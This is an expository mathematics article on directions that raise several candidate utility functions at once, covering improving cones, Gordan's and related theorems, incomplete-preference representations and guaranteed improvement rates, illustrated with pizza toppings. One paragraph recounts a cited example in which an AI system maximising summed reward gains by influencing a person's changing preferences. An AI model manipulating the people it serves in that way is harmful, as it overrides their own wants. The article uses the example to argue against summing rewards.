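# Directions that improve every candidate utility function at once

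## What is a direction that improves every candidate utility function?

A utility function assigns a number to every possible state of affairs, with higher numbers for better states. An agent, such as a person, a committee or a computer program, may have several candidate utility functions and not know which is right. One cautious policy is to make only the changes that raise all of them. If the state can vary continuously, as a budget or the settings of a machine can, each small change has a direction. To follow the policy, the agent looks for a common improving direction, which is one that increases every candidate function at once.

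Unanimity is a familiar idea in economics. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) uses a model that Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok introduced in 2004, in which a person unsure of their own tastes has a whole set of utility functions. The person ranks one gamble at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. If the functions disagree, the person reserves judgment. In multi-objective optimisation, the mathematics of pursuing several objectives at once, *Hölder continuity of the steepest descent direction for multiobjective optimization* (Svaiter, 2018) credits a 1980 paper by H. Mukai with the first method that improves all the objectives at every step. In AI, *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about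 human lives should not have an objective function in the strict sense. It explores partially ordered preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked, as one replacement.

*Why Subagents?* (2019) describes a committee that must agree unanimously to any change in a pizza. One member prefers to have pepperoni and the other prefers to have mushrooms, each regardless of the other topping. The mathematics is the same for a single uncertain agent, such as someone ordering for a friend who they know cares about exactly one of the toppings, but they forget which. Adding both toppings to a plain pizza is an improvement whichever one the friend cares about. Swapping one topping for the other makes the pizza worse if the friend cares about the one removed, so an agent who requires improvement in both cases won't swap in either direction.

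The essay presented such a committee as free of waste, but John Wentworth, its author, withdrew that claim in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). He concedes there that an agent with gaps in its preferences can do strictly better, by those same preferences, if it commits in advance to a more complete set. This is an objection to waiting for unanimity as a policy. It doesn't change which directions have unanimous support, and those can be determined exactly.

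### Gradients, half-spaces and cones

Suppose d numbers describe the current state. For the pizza, d is 2, and the numbers are grams of pepperoni and grams of mushrooms. The gradient of a utility function u_i at the current state, written g_i, lists how fast u_i rises as each number increases while the others stay fixed. A direction v is also a list of d numbers, one for the change in each coordinate of the state. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the inner product g_i·v, which is the rate at which u_i changes as the state starts to move along v. With a gradient of (3, −1) and a direction of (1, 2), the rate is 3 − 2 = 1, so u_i rises.

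The same rate equals the length of g_i times the length of v times the cosine of the angle between them. Lengths are positive, so the sign depends only on the angle. Directions less than 90° from the gradient raise u_i, and directions more than 90° from it lower u_i. Directions at exactly 90° leave u_i flat, at least initially, and form a hyperplane (a line if d is 2, a plane if d is 3) that cuts the space of directions in half. The directions that raise u_i form the open half-space on the gradient's side, which excludes the hyperplane itself. If the gradient is zero, as at the top of a hill, no direction has a positive rate, so there is no such half-space.

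A common improving direction must lie in the half-space of every candidate utility u_1 to u_k, so the set of all such directions is the overlap of these k half-spaces. *On Gradient-Based Local Search to Hybridize Multi-objective Evolutionary Algorithms* (Lara, Schütze and Coello Coello, 2013) and *A New Linear Programming Approach and a New Backtracking Strategy* (Della Santa, 2024) describe essentially this overlap for minimisation, with the signs reversed and the boundaries included. The overlap, called the improving cone, is a convex cone, meaning a set that contains every positive multiple of each of its members and the sum of any two. If g_i·v and g_i·w are positive for every i, then so are g_i·(cv) = c(g_i·v) for any c > 0 and g_i·(v + w) = g_i·v + g_i·w. The closed version of the improving cone also includes directions that leave some of the utilities flat.

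The gradient hull is the convex hull of the gradients, which is the set of all weighted averages λ_1 g_1 + … + λ_k g_k with non-negative weights that sum to one. For two gradients it is the segment that joins their tips, and for three it is usually a triangle. By Gordan's theorem, the improving cone is non-empty exactly when the gradient hull does not contain the origin.

### Two utilities and the angle between them

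On the pizza, let u_1 be the grams of pepperoni and u_2 the grams of mushrooms. Then g_1 = (1, 0) and g_2 = (0, 1), and a direction v = (a, b) raises u_1 at rate a and u_2 at rate b. It improves both exactly when a and b are positive, so the improving cone is the positive quadrant of the plane, a quarter of all directions. Directions in the opposite quadrant reduce both toppings and lower both utilities. In the other two quadrants, one topping increases while the other decreases, so one utility rises and the other falls.

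The shares for any other angle θ between two gradients follow from a lemma in Goemans and Williamson's *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming* (1995). The probability that a random direction has inner products of opposite sign with two vectors at angle θ is θ/π. Har-Peled (2022), in *Approximate Max Cut*, gives a short proof. In the plane, the lines perpendicular to the two vectors cross at angle θ and form a double wedge. The inner products have opposite signs exactly when the random direction falls inside this wedge, which takes up 2θ of the full circle's 2π, so the probability is θ/π.

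If the gradients of two utilities are at an angle θ, the utilities disagree on a share θ/π of directions. The remaining 1 − θ/π either raise both utilities or lower both. Reversing a direction that raises both gives one that lowers both, so the two kinds are equally common, and each makes up (π−θ)/2π of all directions.

| Angle θ | Raise both | Lower both | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
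| 60° | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 90° | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 120° | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The formula does not include the number of dimensions. Only the part of v in the plane of the two gradients affects g_1·v and g_2·v, and if v is uniformly random on the sphere, then by symmetry the direction of that part is uniformly random on the circle. However, the formula treats θ as fixed, and how large θ is likely to be can depend a lot on the dimension.

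Machine-learning researchers often use the angle only to test whether two gradients conflict. *ProSocialAlign* (2025), which presents a method for steering a language model's output, follows earlier work in counting two gradients as in conflict when the cosine of the angle between them is negative, that is, when θ exceeds 90°. Gradients that conflict in this sense can still share directions that raise both utilities. At 120°, following either gradient lowers the other utility, but one direction in six raises both. The improving cone of two non-zero gradients is empty only when θ is exactly 180°.

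Two objectives can interfere with each other even when some direction improves both. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained reward models (networks that score a language model's answers) on helpfulness, on harmlessness and on both together. The mixed models frequently did worse than the single-purpose ones, and neurons that promoted one quality often suppressed the other. These results are compatible with any angle below 180° between the two objectives' gradients, so they don't rule out a direction that improves both.

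### Pareto improvements and Pareto-optimal points

*Economics cannot isolate itself from political theory* (2017) defines a Pareto improvement as a change that at least one person prefers to the old state and that everyone else likes at least as well. If candidate utility functions take the place of people, a small enough move along a common improving direction is always a Pareto improvement. It also meets a stricter standard, because every utility rises. Adding only mushrooms to the pizza raises u_2 and leaves u_1 unchanged, so it is a Pareto improvement too. The committee in *Why Subagents?* would approve it, since its members oppose only what lowers their own utility. But the direction (0, 1) lies on the edge of the improving cone, not inside it.

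A point is Pareto-optimal if no feasible change from it is a Pareto improvement, so that raising any one utility means lowering another. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Ho and Yu, 2026) distinguishes this from weak Pareto optimality, which requires only that no feasible change improves all the objectives together. Suppose the pizzeria allows at most 100 grams of each topping. A pizza with 100 grams of pepperoni and 40 of mushrooms is weakly Pareto-optimal, since the pepperoni cannot increase, but it is not Pareto-optimal, since the mushrooms can. An agent that only made changes that raise every candidate utility would stop there, even though adding 60 grams of mushrooms would raise one utility without lowering the other.

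An example from Lara and colleagues involves a trade-off. With the signs flipped, their two functions are u_1 = −(x² + y²) and u_2 = −((x − 10)² + y²). Each utility falls with the squared distance from an ideal point, which is (0, 0) for u_1 and (10, 0) for u_2. The Pareto-optimal points are those on the straight segment between the two ideals. From any point off the segment, a step towards the nearest point on it shortens both distances, but on the segment, moving closer to one ideal means moving further from the other.

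Each gradient here points at its own ideal, so θ is the angle between the directions to the two ideals. At (5, 100) that angle is just under 6°, and about 48% of directions raise both utilities. At (5, 5) it is 90° and the share is 25%. At (5, 1) it is about 157° and the share is 6%. On the segment between the ideals, no direction raises both. Lara and colleagues describe this as the usual course of a search: far from the Pareto-optimal points, the gradients nearly align and almost half of all random directions qualify, while near those points few do.

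Neither half of that description holds in general. In the pizza example, the gradients are at a right angle however far the order is from ideal. At (−0.1, 0), just beyond the end of the segment, both ideals lie in the same direction, so half of all directions improve both utilities, even though the point is right next to a Pareto-optimal one. Svaiter notes, however, that smooth utilities have no common improving direction at any Pareto-optimal point in the interior of the feasible region. Such a point is therefore Pareto-stationary, meaning that its gradient hull contains the origin.

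### Small moves

A gradient gives a utility function's rates of change only at the current point, so the analysis is first-order and reliable for small moves. If v is a common improving direction, moving a distance t along v raises every utility as long as t is small enough, and the limit on t depends on how sharply the utilities curve.

At the point (5, 5) in the example with two ideals, the gradients are (−10, −10) and (10, −10). The direction (0.6, −0.8) has length one and raises u_1 at rate 2 and u_2 at rate 14. After a move of length t in this direction, u_1 has changed by 2t − t² and u_2 by 14t − t². Both are higher at t = 1, but u_1 is back at its starting value by t = 2, and at t = 3 it is 3 below where it started while u_2 is 33 above. An agent that computed its direction once and kept moving that way would eventually lower u_1 and break its own rule, so it has to recompute the gradients,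 or check the utilities themselves, as it moves.

Curvature is also why we require strictly positive rates. From the same point, the direction (1, −1) is at a right angle to g_1, so the initial rate of u_1 is zero and the direction belongs to the closed version of the cone. But moving t times that direction changes u_1 by −2t², so u_1 falls however small the move. Lara and colleagues include such boundary directions in their definition and say that a small move along any of them improves all the objectives, which is false in their own example. In the pizza example, boundary directions are harmless because the utilities are linear, so adding only mushrooms never lowers u_1.

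### No common scale

The test for a common improving direction uses only the sign of each g_i·v. Multiplying u_1 by 1,000 or adding a constant to it may lengthen its gradient but doesn't change the gradient's direction, so the half-space stays the same. Kurata and Nakamura therefore treat utility functions that differ only by a positive multiple and a constant as equivalent. The agent does not have to decide how many units of u_1 are worth one unit of u_2. Adding the utilities together would require that decision, even if only implicitly.

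*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives an example in which adding up rewards leads to a bad choice. An AI system can influence a person whose reward function, which measures what the person wants, changes over time. There are two possible reward functions, and under each of them the best course is never to influence the person. But if the system maximises total reward, scoring each moment by the function the person has at that moment, influence becomes optimal. One function yields larger numbers, so the system can raise the total by keeping the person in the state where that function applies. This happens because the total switches between scales partway through. A sum of both functions with fixed positive weights could not favour an option that both rank lower. A rule that required both functions to agree would exclude the influence, however large the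 numbers were.

The lengths of the gradients begin to matter when the agent asks how much each utility rises, and not merely whether it does.

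## When does such a direction exist?

With two candidate utilities, the angle between the gradients settles whether a common improving direction exists. With three or more, the angles between pairs are not enough. The general test goes back to a six-page paper of 1873 by Gordan, *Ueber die Auflösung linearer Gleichungen mit reellen Coefficienten* ("On the solution of linear equations with real coefficients"). Applied to gradients, Gordan's theorem is that exactly one of these exists:

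- a common improving direction, which is a v with g_i·v > 0 for every i;
- cancelling weights, which are numbers λ_1 to λ_k, none negative and not all zero, with λ_1 g_1 + … + λ_k g_k = 0.

Dividing the weights by their total makes them sum to one, and the weighted gradients still sum to zero. So weights that cancel the gradients exist exactly when the convex hull of the gradients contains the origin.

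### Why exactly one of them exists

Suppose v is a common improving direction and the λ_i are cancelling weights. The weighted sum of the gradients is zero, so its inner product with v is zero. But that inner product is also λ_1(g_1·v) + … + λ_k(g_k·v), which is positive because every rate g_i·v is positive, no weight is negative and at least one weight is positive. So a common improving direction and cancelling weights cannot both exist.

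It remains to show that a direction exists whenever cancelling weights don't. The course notes *Convex Separation Theorems* prove the underlying result using the point nearest the origin. The gradient hull of finitely many gradients is closed and bounded, so it has such a point, v. If the hull does not contain the origin, v is not zero.

Now suppose that some point x of the hull had v·(x − v) < 0. The hull is convex, so it contains the whole segment from v to x. The point a fraction t of the way along has squared distance from the origin

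|v|² + 2t v·(x − v) + t²|x − v|².

For small t, the negative middle term outweighs the last one, so this point is closer to the origin than v. But v is the closest point in the hull, so no such x exists. Every x in the hull therefore satisfies v·x ≥ |v|² > 0. The gradients are in the hull, so moving along v raises every utility.

For the two pizza toppings, the hull is the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and its nearest point to the origin is (1/2, 1/2). Adding the toppings in equal amounts raises both utilities. The length of v measures how much every utility can increase.

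### Weights as a proof of impossibility

Cancelling weights prove that no direction raises every utility, and anyone can check them with some multiplication and addition. Trying a million random directions without finding one that works would not prove this, because the improving cone could be very narrow.

Border (2020), in *Inequalities and alternatives*, describes the theorem in terms of consistency. If we multiply each requirement g_i·v > 0 by its weight λ_i and add the results, the gradients on the left cancel, so the requirements together imply that 0 > 0. Border's notes also include a version for rational numbers, due to Stoer and Witzgall, in which the weights are integers. The check therefore needs no rounding if every entry of every gradient is rational.

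A single calculation can find either a common improving direction or cancelling weights, whichever exists. *Complexity of gradient descent for multiobjective optimization* (Fliege, Vaz and Vicente, 2018) uses one for minimisation. With the signs changed for maximisation, it picks the v that maximises (smallest g_i·v) − |v|²/2. This v is always a weighted average of the gradients. If v is non-zero, it is a common improving direction, and if it is zero, the weights in that average are cancelling weights.

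To see cancelling weights at work, suppose the friend who is getting the pizza might instead be on a diet and want as little topping as possible. This adds a third candidate utility, minus the total grams of topping, with gradient g_3 = (−1, −1). Weights of 1/3 each give

1/3 (1, 0) + 1/3 (0, 1) + 1/3 (−1, −1) = (0, 0),

so no change to the two toppings raises all three utilities (though a further ingredient that suited all three could).

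Some direction improves any two of the three utility functions. Adding both toppings raises u_1 and u_2. Adding one gram of pepperoni and removing two of mushrooms raises u_1 and u_3, while adding one gram of mushrooms and removing two of pepperoni raises u_2 and u_3. The angles between these pairs of gradients are 90°, 135° and 135°, so the fractions of all directions that improve both functions in each pair are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. An agent that compared the gradients only two at a time would miss the conflict among all three.

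Border notes that cancelling weights can arise in two ways. One is that the non-negative mixtures of the gradients include some non-zero vector and its negative. This happens in the diet example, where g_1 + g_2 is the negative of g_3, and whenever two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, whatever their lengths. For example, (1, 0) and (−3, 0) cancel with weights of 3/4 and 1/4.

The other way is for a single gradient to be zero, since all the weight can then go on that one. That utility might be constant, so that nothing the agent does affects it, and then it seems pedantic to let it block every change. But it might also be at its peak, where any move lowers it. The gradient is zero in both cases, so an agent that wants to ignore constant utilities needs more information than the gradient.

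### How many utilities it takes to block every direction

Suppose an agent has 1,000 candidate utilities and two quantities to adjust. If no direction improves all 1,000 utilities, then some group of at most three of them already has no common improving direction. With d quantities to adjust, there is such a group of at most d + 1.

This follows from Carathéodory's theorem. *Basic Properties of Convex Sets* states that in a space of dimension m, convex combinations of at most m + 1 points are enough to form the convex hull of a set. So if the gradient hull contains the origin, some weighted average of at most d + 1 of the gradients is zero.

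The reduction removes gradients one at a time for as long as more than d + 1 of the cancelling weights λ_i are positive. Since the gradients are vectors in d dimensions, any d + 2 of those with positive weights have coefficients μ_i, not all zero, that sum to zero and satisfy μ_1 g_1 + μ_2 g_2 + … = 0. Subtracting a multiple of the μ_i from the corresponding λ_i leaves the total weight unchanged, and the gradients still cancel. Some of the μ_i are positive, so as the multiple grows from zero, one of the weights eventually reaches zero. The gradient whose weight reaches zero first is dropped, and the process repeats until at most d + 1 gradients remain.

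No smaller bound holds for every case. Suppose d utilities each rise with a different coordinate, and one more falls with the sum of the coordinates. These d + 1 utilities have no common improving direction, but any d of them do. With d = 2, this is the diet example. Sometimes fewer utilities are enough to rule out a common improving direction. Two with opposite gradients, or one with a zero gradient, do so in any number of dimensions.

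Conversely, if every group of d + 1 candidates from a finite list has a common improving direction, then so does the whole list. This is useful if d is small. It doesn't help with a neural network that has millions of adjustable numbers and only a handful of objectives, because the only group to check is the full list.

The agent can also use a small blocking group to decide what information to look for. If the agent could rule out one member of a smallest blocking group, the rest of that group would share an improving direction, though other blocking groups might remain.

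### Raising some, lowering none, and obeying constraints

Several theorems related to Gordan's each pair a kind of direction with the weights that rule it out. In every row of this table, exactly one of the two exists.

| Theorem | Direction v | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gordan, 1873 | g_i·v > 0 for every i | Σ λ_i g_i = 0, with λ_i ≥ 0 and not all zero |
| Stiemke, 1915 | g_i·v ≥ 0 for every i, and > 0 for at least one | Σ λ_i g_i = 0, with every λ_i > 0 |
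| Motzkin, 1930s | g_i·v > 0 for every i, b_j·v ≥ 0 for every j, c_l·v = 0 for every l | Σ λ_i g_i + Σ μ_j b_j + Σ ν_l c_l = 0, with λ_i ≥ 0 and not all zero, μ_j ≥ 0, and ν_l of any sign |
| Farkas, 1902 | g_i·v ≥ 0 for every i, and h·v < 0 | h = Σ λ_i g_i, with λ_i ≥ 0 |

In the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Motzkin transposition theorem*, the other three appear as special cases of Motzkin's.

Stiemke's theorem applies when an agent wants to raise at least one utility and lower none. Suppose one candidate utility increases with pepperoni, another decreases with it, and a third increases with mushrooms, so that their gradients are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Weights of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 cancel the gradients, so no direction raises all three utilities. But only the third gradient has a mushroom component, so any cancelling weights must give it zero. The weights therefore can't all be positive,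 and by Stiemke's theorem some direction, such as adding mushrooms, raises at least one utility and lowers none. In the diet example the cancelling weights are all positive, so no direction achieves even this weaker improvement.

To prove Stiemke's theorem, Border considers the list of initial rates of change (g_1·v, …, g_k·v) that each direction v produces. These lists form a linear subspace. If no direction is an improvement in Stiemke's sense, the subspace contains no list of non-negative numbers that sum to one. A hyperplane then separates the subspace from the set of all such lists, and the entries of a vector perpendicular to the hyperplane are the positive weights.

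Morris's theorem, which Border also gives, covers cases between Gordan's and Stiemke's. Given a list of groups of utilities that count as sufficient, the agent looks for a direction that lowers no utility and raises every member of at least one sufficient group. No such direction exists exactly when there are cancelling weights that give every sufficient group at least one positive weight. In the example with two candidates opposed over pepperoni, suppose any two of the three utilities are sufficient. The weights 1/2, 1/2 and 0 give every pair at least one positive weight, so the agent cannot raise two utilities without lowering the other.

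Motzkin's theorem extends the test to cases with constraints. If a pizza already has the most pepperoni the pizzeria allows, a permitted direction v must satisfy b·v ≥ 0 with b = (−1, 0). Because g_1 + b = 0, no permitted direction raises both utilities, even though their gradients are at a right angle. Fixing the total weight of toppings also rules out such a direction, because it requires c·v = 0 with c = (1, 1), and g_1 + g_2 − c = 0. An agent that applied Gordan's theorem to the gradients alone would miss both constraints.

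### Dual cones

If h is the gradient of an additional utility function, then by Farkas' lemma either h is a non-negative combination of the existing gradients, or some direction lowers the new utility without lowering any of the existing ones.

The same fact has a geometric form. The gradient cone is the set of all mixtures λ_1 g_1 + … + λ_k g_k with non-negative weights, which needn't sum to one. The dual cone of a set consists of the vectors whose inner product with every member of the set is at least zero. If v lowers none of the utilities, each g_i·v is at least zero, and so is the inner product of v with any mixture of the gradients. The closed version of the improving cone is therefore the dual of the gradient cone. Hu and colleagues use these two cones to analyse training with several objectives and call the members of the dual cone non-conflicting directions.

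Taking the dual a second time gives back the gradient cone. As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry notes, a set equals the dual of its dual exactly when it is a closed convex cone, and the cone generated by a finite list of vectors is always closed. So anyone who knew every direction in the closed improving cone could work out the gradient cone, but not the list of candidates, because many lists generate the same cone.

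Adding a candidate whose gradient is already in the gradient cone doesn't rule out any direction that improves all the existing candidates. If g_new = λ_1 g_1 + … + λ_k g_k with non-negative weights that are not all zero, then any direction that raises u_1 to u_k also raises the new utility. In the pizza example, an agent could add a thousand utilities of the form "a times the pepperoni plus b times the mushrooms", with a and b positive, and a quarter of all directions would still raise every one of them. Adding only the diet utility would leave no direction that raises every candidate.

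A less extreme addition is a candidate with gradient (2, −1), for a friend who loves pepperoni and mildly dislikes mushrooms. This gradient lies outside the gradient cone, so adding it shrinks the improving cone. In the plane, the angle of the improving cone is 180° minus the angle of the gradient cone. The gradient cone widens from 90° to about 117°, so the improving cone narrows from 90° to about 63°. The original pepperoni gradient is now redundant, since (1, 0) is half of (2, −1) plus half of (0, 1), and the agent could delete it without changing which directions qualify. The size of the improving cone depends on how widely the gradients spread, so extra candidates matter only if they increase that spread.

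### Infinitely many candidates

An agent that is unsure about a continuous quantity, such as the exchange rate between two goods, has infinitely many candidate utility functions. The proof of Gordan's theorem still works if the set of gradients is compact, which in d dimensions means it is bounded and contains all its limit points. Without compactness, the theorem can fail.

Suppose the gradients have length one and point at every angle from 0° up to, but not including, 180°. Then no direction improves every candidate. Such a direction would have to be less than 90° from the gradient at 0°, so its angle would be below 90°, but then some gradient close enough to 180° would be more than 90° away from it. There are no cancelling weights either. Every gradient except the one at 0° has a positive vertical component, so cancelling weights would have to be zero on all of those. That leaves only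 the gradient (1, 0), and no positive multiple of it is zero.

Any finite selection from this set has a common improving direction, because its largest angle is below 180°. The rule about groups of d + 1 therefore fails here too, since every three candidates have a common improving direction but the whole set does not. Gordan's theorem holds again if the missing gradient at 180° is added, because that gradient and the one at 0° cancel.

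The proof breaks at the step that separates the hull from the origin. The theorem for strongly separating two disjoint convex sets requires one to be compact and the other closed (Border 2016, *Separating Hyperplane Theorems*). The origin by itself is compact, so the gradient hull has to be closed. In d dimensions, a compact set of gradients always has a closed hull, but a closed, unbounded set may not. For example, the gradients (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−2, 1), (−3, 1) and so on form a closed set, but they have neither a common improving direction nor cancelling weights.

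An infinite set of candidates may have a common improving direction even though no move raises them all. Suppose the state is a single number x, currently zero, and the candidates are u_n = x/n − x² for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Increasing x from zero initially raises u_n at rate 1/n, so the direction improves every candidate. But a move of size t raises u_n only if t is less than 1/n, so any move, however small, lowers infinitely many of them. Compactness keeps the rates along a common improving direction above some fixed positive number. If the curvature of the utilities is also bounded, one sufficiently small move raises them all.

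The set of candidates can be infinite, for example when the agent has an estimate ĝ of the correct gradient and knows only that the estimate is off by at most an angle θ. The candidates are then all the gradients within θ of ĝ. They can have any positive length, but rescaling them all to length one makes the set compact without changing any half-space.

In this case, if θ is below 90°, the improving cone consists of every direction v less than 90° − θ from ĝ. Each candidate is at most θ from ĝ, so it is less than 90° from any such v, and moving along v raises every candidate's utility. If v is 90° − θ or more from ĝ, some candidate does not improve. In the plane containing ĝ and v, the candidate at angle θ from ĝ on the side opposite v is at least 90° from v, so its utility does not rise.

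If the agent's estimate of the gradient is off by at most 10°, any direction within 80° of the estimate improves every candidate utility function. Only directions within 10° do so if the error can be as large as 80°. The estimate itself always works if the maximum error θ is below 90°, even though there are infinitely many candidates. At 90°, some candidates have exactly opposite gradients, so no direction improves them all.

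If the agent knows that the length of the error is at most r, with r smaller than |ĝ|, the largest possible angle θ satisfies sin θ = r/|ĝ|, and the test becomes ĝ·v > r|v|. For example, if r is half the length of the estimate, θ is 30° and the agent can accept any direction less than 60° from ĝ.

### Incomplete preferences

Economists arrived at the same cones by asking whether a set of utility functions could describe the preferences of a person who cannot rank every pair of options. Standard expected utility theory assumes completeness, meaning that for any two gambles the person prefers one or is indifferent. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern suggested that dropping this assumption would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they did not develop the idea.

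A gamble, or lottery, gives each outcome a probability. Replacing lottery q with lottery p changes the expected utility by the sum over outcomes of each outcome's utility times its change in probability. This sum is the inner product of u, the list of utilities, with p − q, so u acts as a gradient and p − q as a direction. Because expected utility is linear in the probabilities, the formula holds for large changes as well as small ones.

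Suppose a person could get a plain pizza, a pepperoni pizza or a mushroom pizza. One candidate utility function is 1 for pepperoni and 0 otherwise, and the other is 1 for mushroom and 0 otherwise. Replacing a guaranteed plain pizza with an even chance of pepperoni or mushroom changes the probabilities by (−1, 1/2, 1/2) and raises both expected utilities by 1/2. Replacing that gamble with a guaranteed pepperoni pizza raises the first expected utility by 1/2 and lowers the second by 1/2, so the person leaves those two options unranked.

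In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok showed that if the set of prizes is a compact metric space, such as a finite list or a range of amounts of money, such a set of utilities exists exactly when the preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and continuity. Independence means that mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery preserves their ranking, and continuity means that rankings carry over to limits. The person then ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when every utility function in the set does.

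Manolo (2002), a text with the same title and abstract, gives a proof by duality. The proof uses all positive multiples of the differences p − q where the person ranks p at least as high as q. By the independence and continuity axioms, these form a closed convex cone. If the person doesn't rank p at least as high as q, then p − q lies outside the cone, and a hyperplane separates the two. The vector perpendicular to the hyperplane is a utility function that respects all the person's rankings but puts p below q.

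The text also shows that two sets of utilities represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same closed convex cone after all the constant functions are added to each. The constants make no difference because the changes in probability always sum to zero. So even someone who knew exactly which gambles a person accepts could infer only the cone, not which functions the person has in mind or how likely they think each one is.

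In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed an earlier utility theory for incomplete preferences, in which a single function rises whenever the person strictly prefers the new lottery and stays the same when they are indifferent. Aumann (1964) corrected one of the theorems, which is false in general but true if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences.

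A single function of this kind cannot show where the person is undecided. In the pizza example, grams of pepperoni plus grams of mushrooms is such a function, since it rises with every change that raises either utility without lowering the other. But it also rises when the agent adds two grams of pepperoni and removes one gram of mushrooms, a change that raises one utility and lowers the other.

In *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), Bewley put the uncertainty in the probabilities instead. The person has one utility function and a set of probability distributions, and prefers one option to another only if it has higher expected utility under every distribution. The expected gain from a change is again an inner product, here between the probabilities of the outcomes and the changes in their utility, so each distribution serves as a gradient. Bewley also assumed inertia, meaning that the person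 leaves the status quo only for something they prefer to it. An agent that moves only in directions that improve every candidate utility function follows a similar rule.

In the representation of Dubra and colleagues, which corresponds to the closed version of the improving cone, some functions in the set may stay level even though the person strictly prefers the new lottery. Evren's (2012) *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* characterises the preferences that can be represented by a compact set of utilities that all rise whenever the person strictly prefers the new lottery. For these preferences, if the available lotteries form a convex set, the lotteries the person might choose are exactly those that maximise some function in the set of utilities.

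Neither property can simply be dropped. If a function can stay the same when an option strictly improves, maximising it may select an inferior option. For instance, a pizza can maximise the pepperoni utility and still have room for more mushrooms. If the set isn't compact, some options the person might choose may not maximise any function in it.

Dubra and colleagues left open whether their result holds for simple lotteries (those with finitely many possible prizes) over an arbitrary set of prizes. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, proved that it holds if the set of prizes is finite or countably infinite but fails if the set is uncountable. In the uncountable case, a convex cone can contain the limit of every convergent sequence of its members and still not be closed in the sense that separation requires. Some preferences then satisfy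 all the axioms even though no set of utility functions represents them.

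## How much can every utility gain from one move?

A common improving direction may raise one utility quickly and another hardly at all. Since any candidate could be the right one, a cautious agent can judge a unit vector v by its slowest rate, the smallest of g_1·v, ..., g_k·v. The guaranteed rate, δ, is the slowest rate of the best direction, or zero if no direction has a positive slowest rate.

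At the point (5, 5) in the example with two ideal points, the direction (0.6, −0.8) has a slowest rate of 2, while (0, −1) raises both utilities at rate 10. The gradient hull can be used to show that no direction has a slowest rate above 10.

### The shortest vector in the gradient hull

Take any direction v of length one and any non-negative weights that sum to one. The smallest of several numbers is never more than their weighted average, so

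smallest g_i·v ≤ λ_1(g_1·v) + … + λ_k(g_k·v) = (λ_1 g_1 + … + λ_k g_k)·v ≤ |λ_1 g_1 + … + λ_k g_k|.

The last step holds because the inner product of a vector with v cannot exceed the vector's length. The length of each vector in the gradient hull is therefore an upper bound on the slowest rate of every direction. The tightest of these bounds is the length of w, the shortest vector in the hull. At (5, 5) the gradients are (−10, −10) and (10, −10), so w is (0, −10) and the bound is 10.

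The direction of w reaches this ceiling. Every gradient satisfies g_i·w ≥ |w|², as shown in the proof of Gordan's theorem. Dividing by |w| shows that moving along w raises every utility at a rate of at least |w| per unit distance. So δ = |w|, and w points in the best direction.

Ramdas and Peña (2014), in *Towards A Deeper Geometric, Analytic and Algorithmic Understanding of Margins*, get the same result from von Neumann's minimax theorem. The problem can be treated as a game in which the agent picks v, with length at most one, and an opponent picks the weights to minimize the weighted average of the rates. If the opponent chooses first, the agent's best reply is to move along the weighted gradient, which gives a rate equal to that gradient's length. The opponent therefore picks the weights that give w. By the theorem, the agent does just as well when choosing first. According to Attouch,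 Garrigos and Goudou (2014), in *A dynamic gradient approach to Pareto optimization with nonsmooth convex objective functions*, Cornet first proved the equivalence for smooth functions, in 1970s work on planning how economies allocate resources.

Every utility with a positive weight in w rises at a rate of exactly δ. The weighted average of the rates along w is δ and no rate is below δ, so no rate with positive weight can be above δ. Utilities with zero weight may rise faster.

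Ramdas and Peña also use δ to strengthen Gordan's theorem. For any number γ ≥ 0, either some direction of length one raises every utility at a rate above γ, or some weighted average of the gradients has length at most γ. Setting γ to zero gives Gordan's theorem, where the second alternative is that the weighted gradients cancel. For larger γ, finding such an average proves that no direction of length one raises every utility at a rate above γ. In the pizza example, equal weights give the average (1/2, 1/2), which has length about 0.707, so no change of length one gram raises both utilities by more than that.

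If the gradient hull contains the origin, δ is zero because the agent can always stay put, but moving could be strictly worse. In the diet example, where the gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), every direction lowers some utility at a rate of at least 0.447. Ramdas and Peña show that this number is the radius of the largest ball around the origin that fits inside the hull, provided the gradients span the whole space, as they do here.

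δ also measures how much error in the gradients the agent can tolerate. An error of length r changes a rate by at most r per unit of movement, so if every gradient is off by less than δ, all the utilities still rise along w. Errors of length δ can be enough to leave no common improving direction. If the true gradients are the estimated ones minus w, the true gradient hull contains the origin.

### More utilities, slower progress

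For the two pizza gradients, δ is 0.707, or 1/√2. With k gradients of length one, all at right angles to each other, w is their plain average. Its squared length is k × (1/k)² = 1/k, so

δ = 1/√k.

With 100 such utilities, the agent can raise all of them together at only a tenth of the rate it could raise any one alone. The squares of a unit-length move's components along 100 perpendicular directions sum to at most one, so if the components are equal, each is at most 0.1.

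Now suppose that every pair of gradients has the same cosine ρ. The average of the gradients has the same inner product with each of them, and hence with every point in the hull, so no point in the hull is shorter. Its squared length is

δ² = (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k = ρ + (1 − ρ)/k.

| Number of utilities, k | δ if ρ = 0 | δ if ρ = 0.25 | δ if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
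| 100 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

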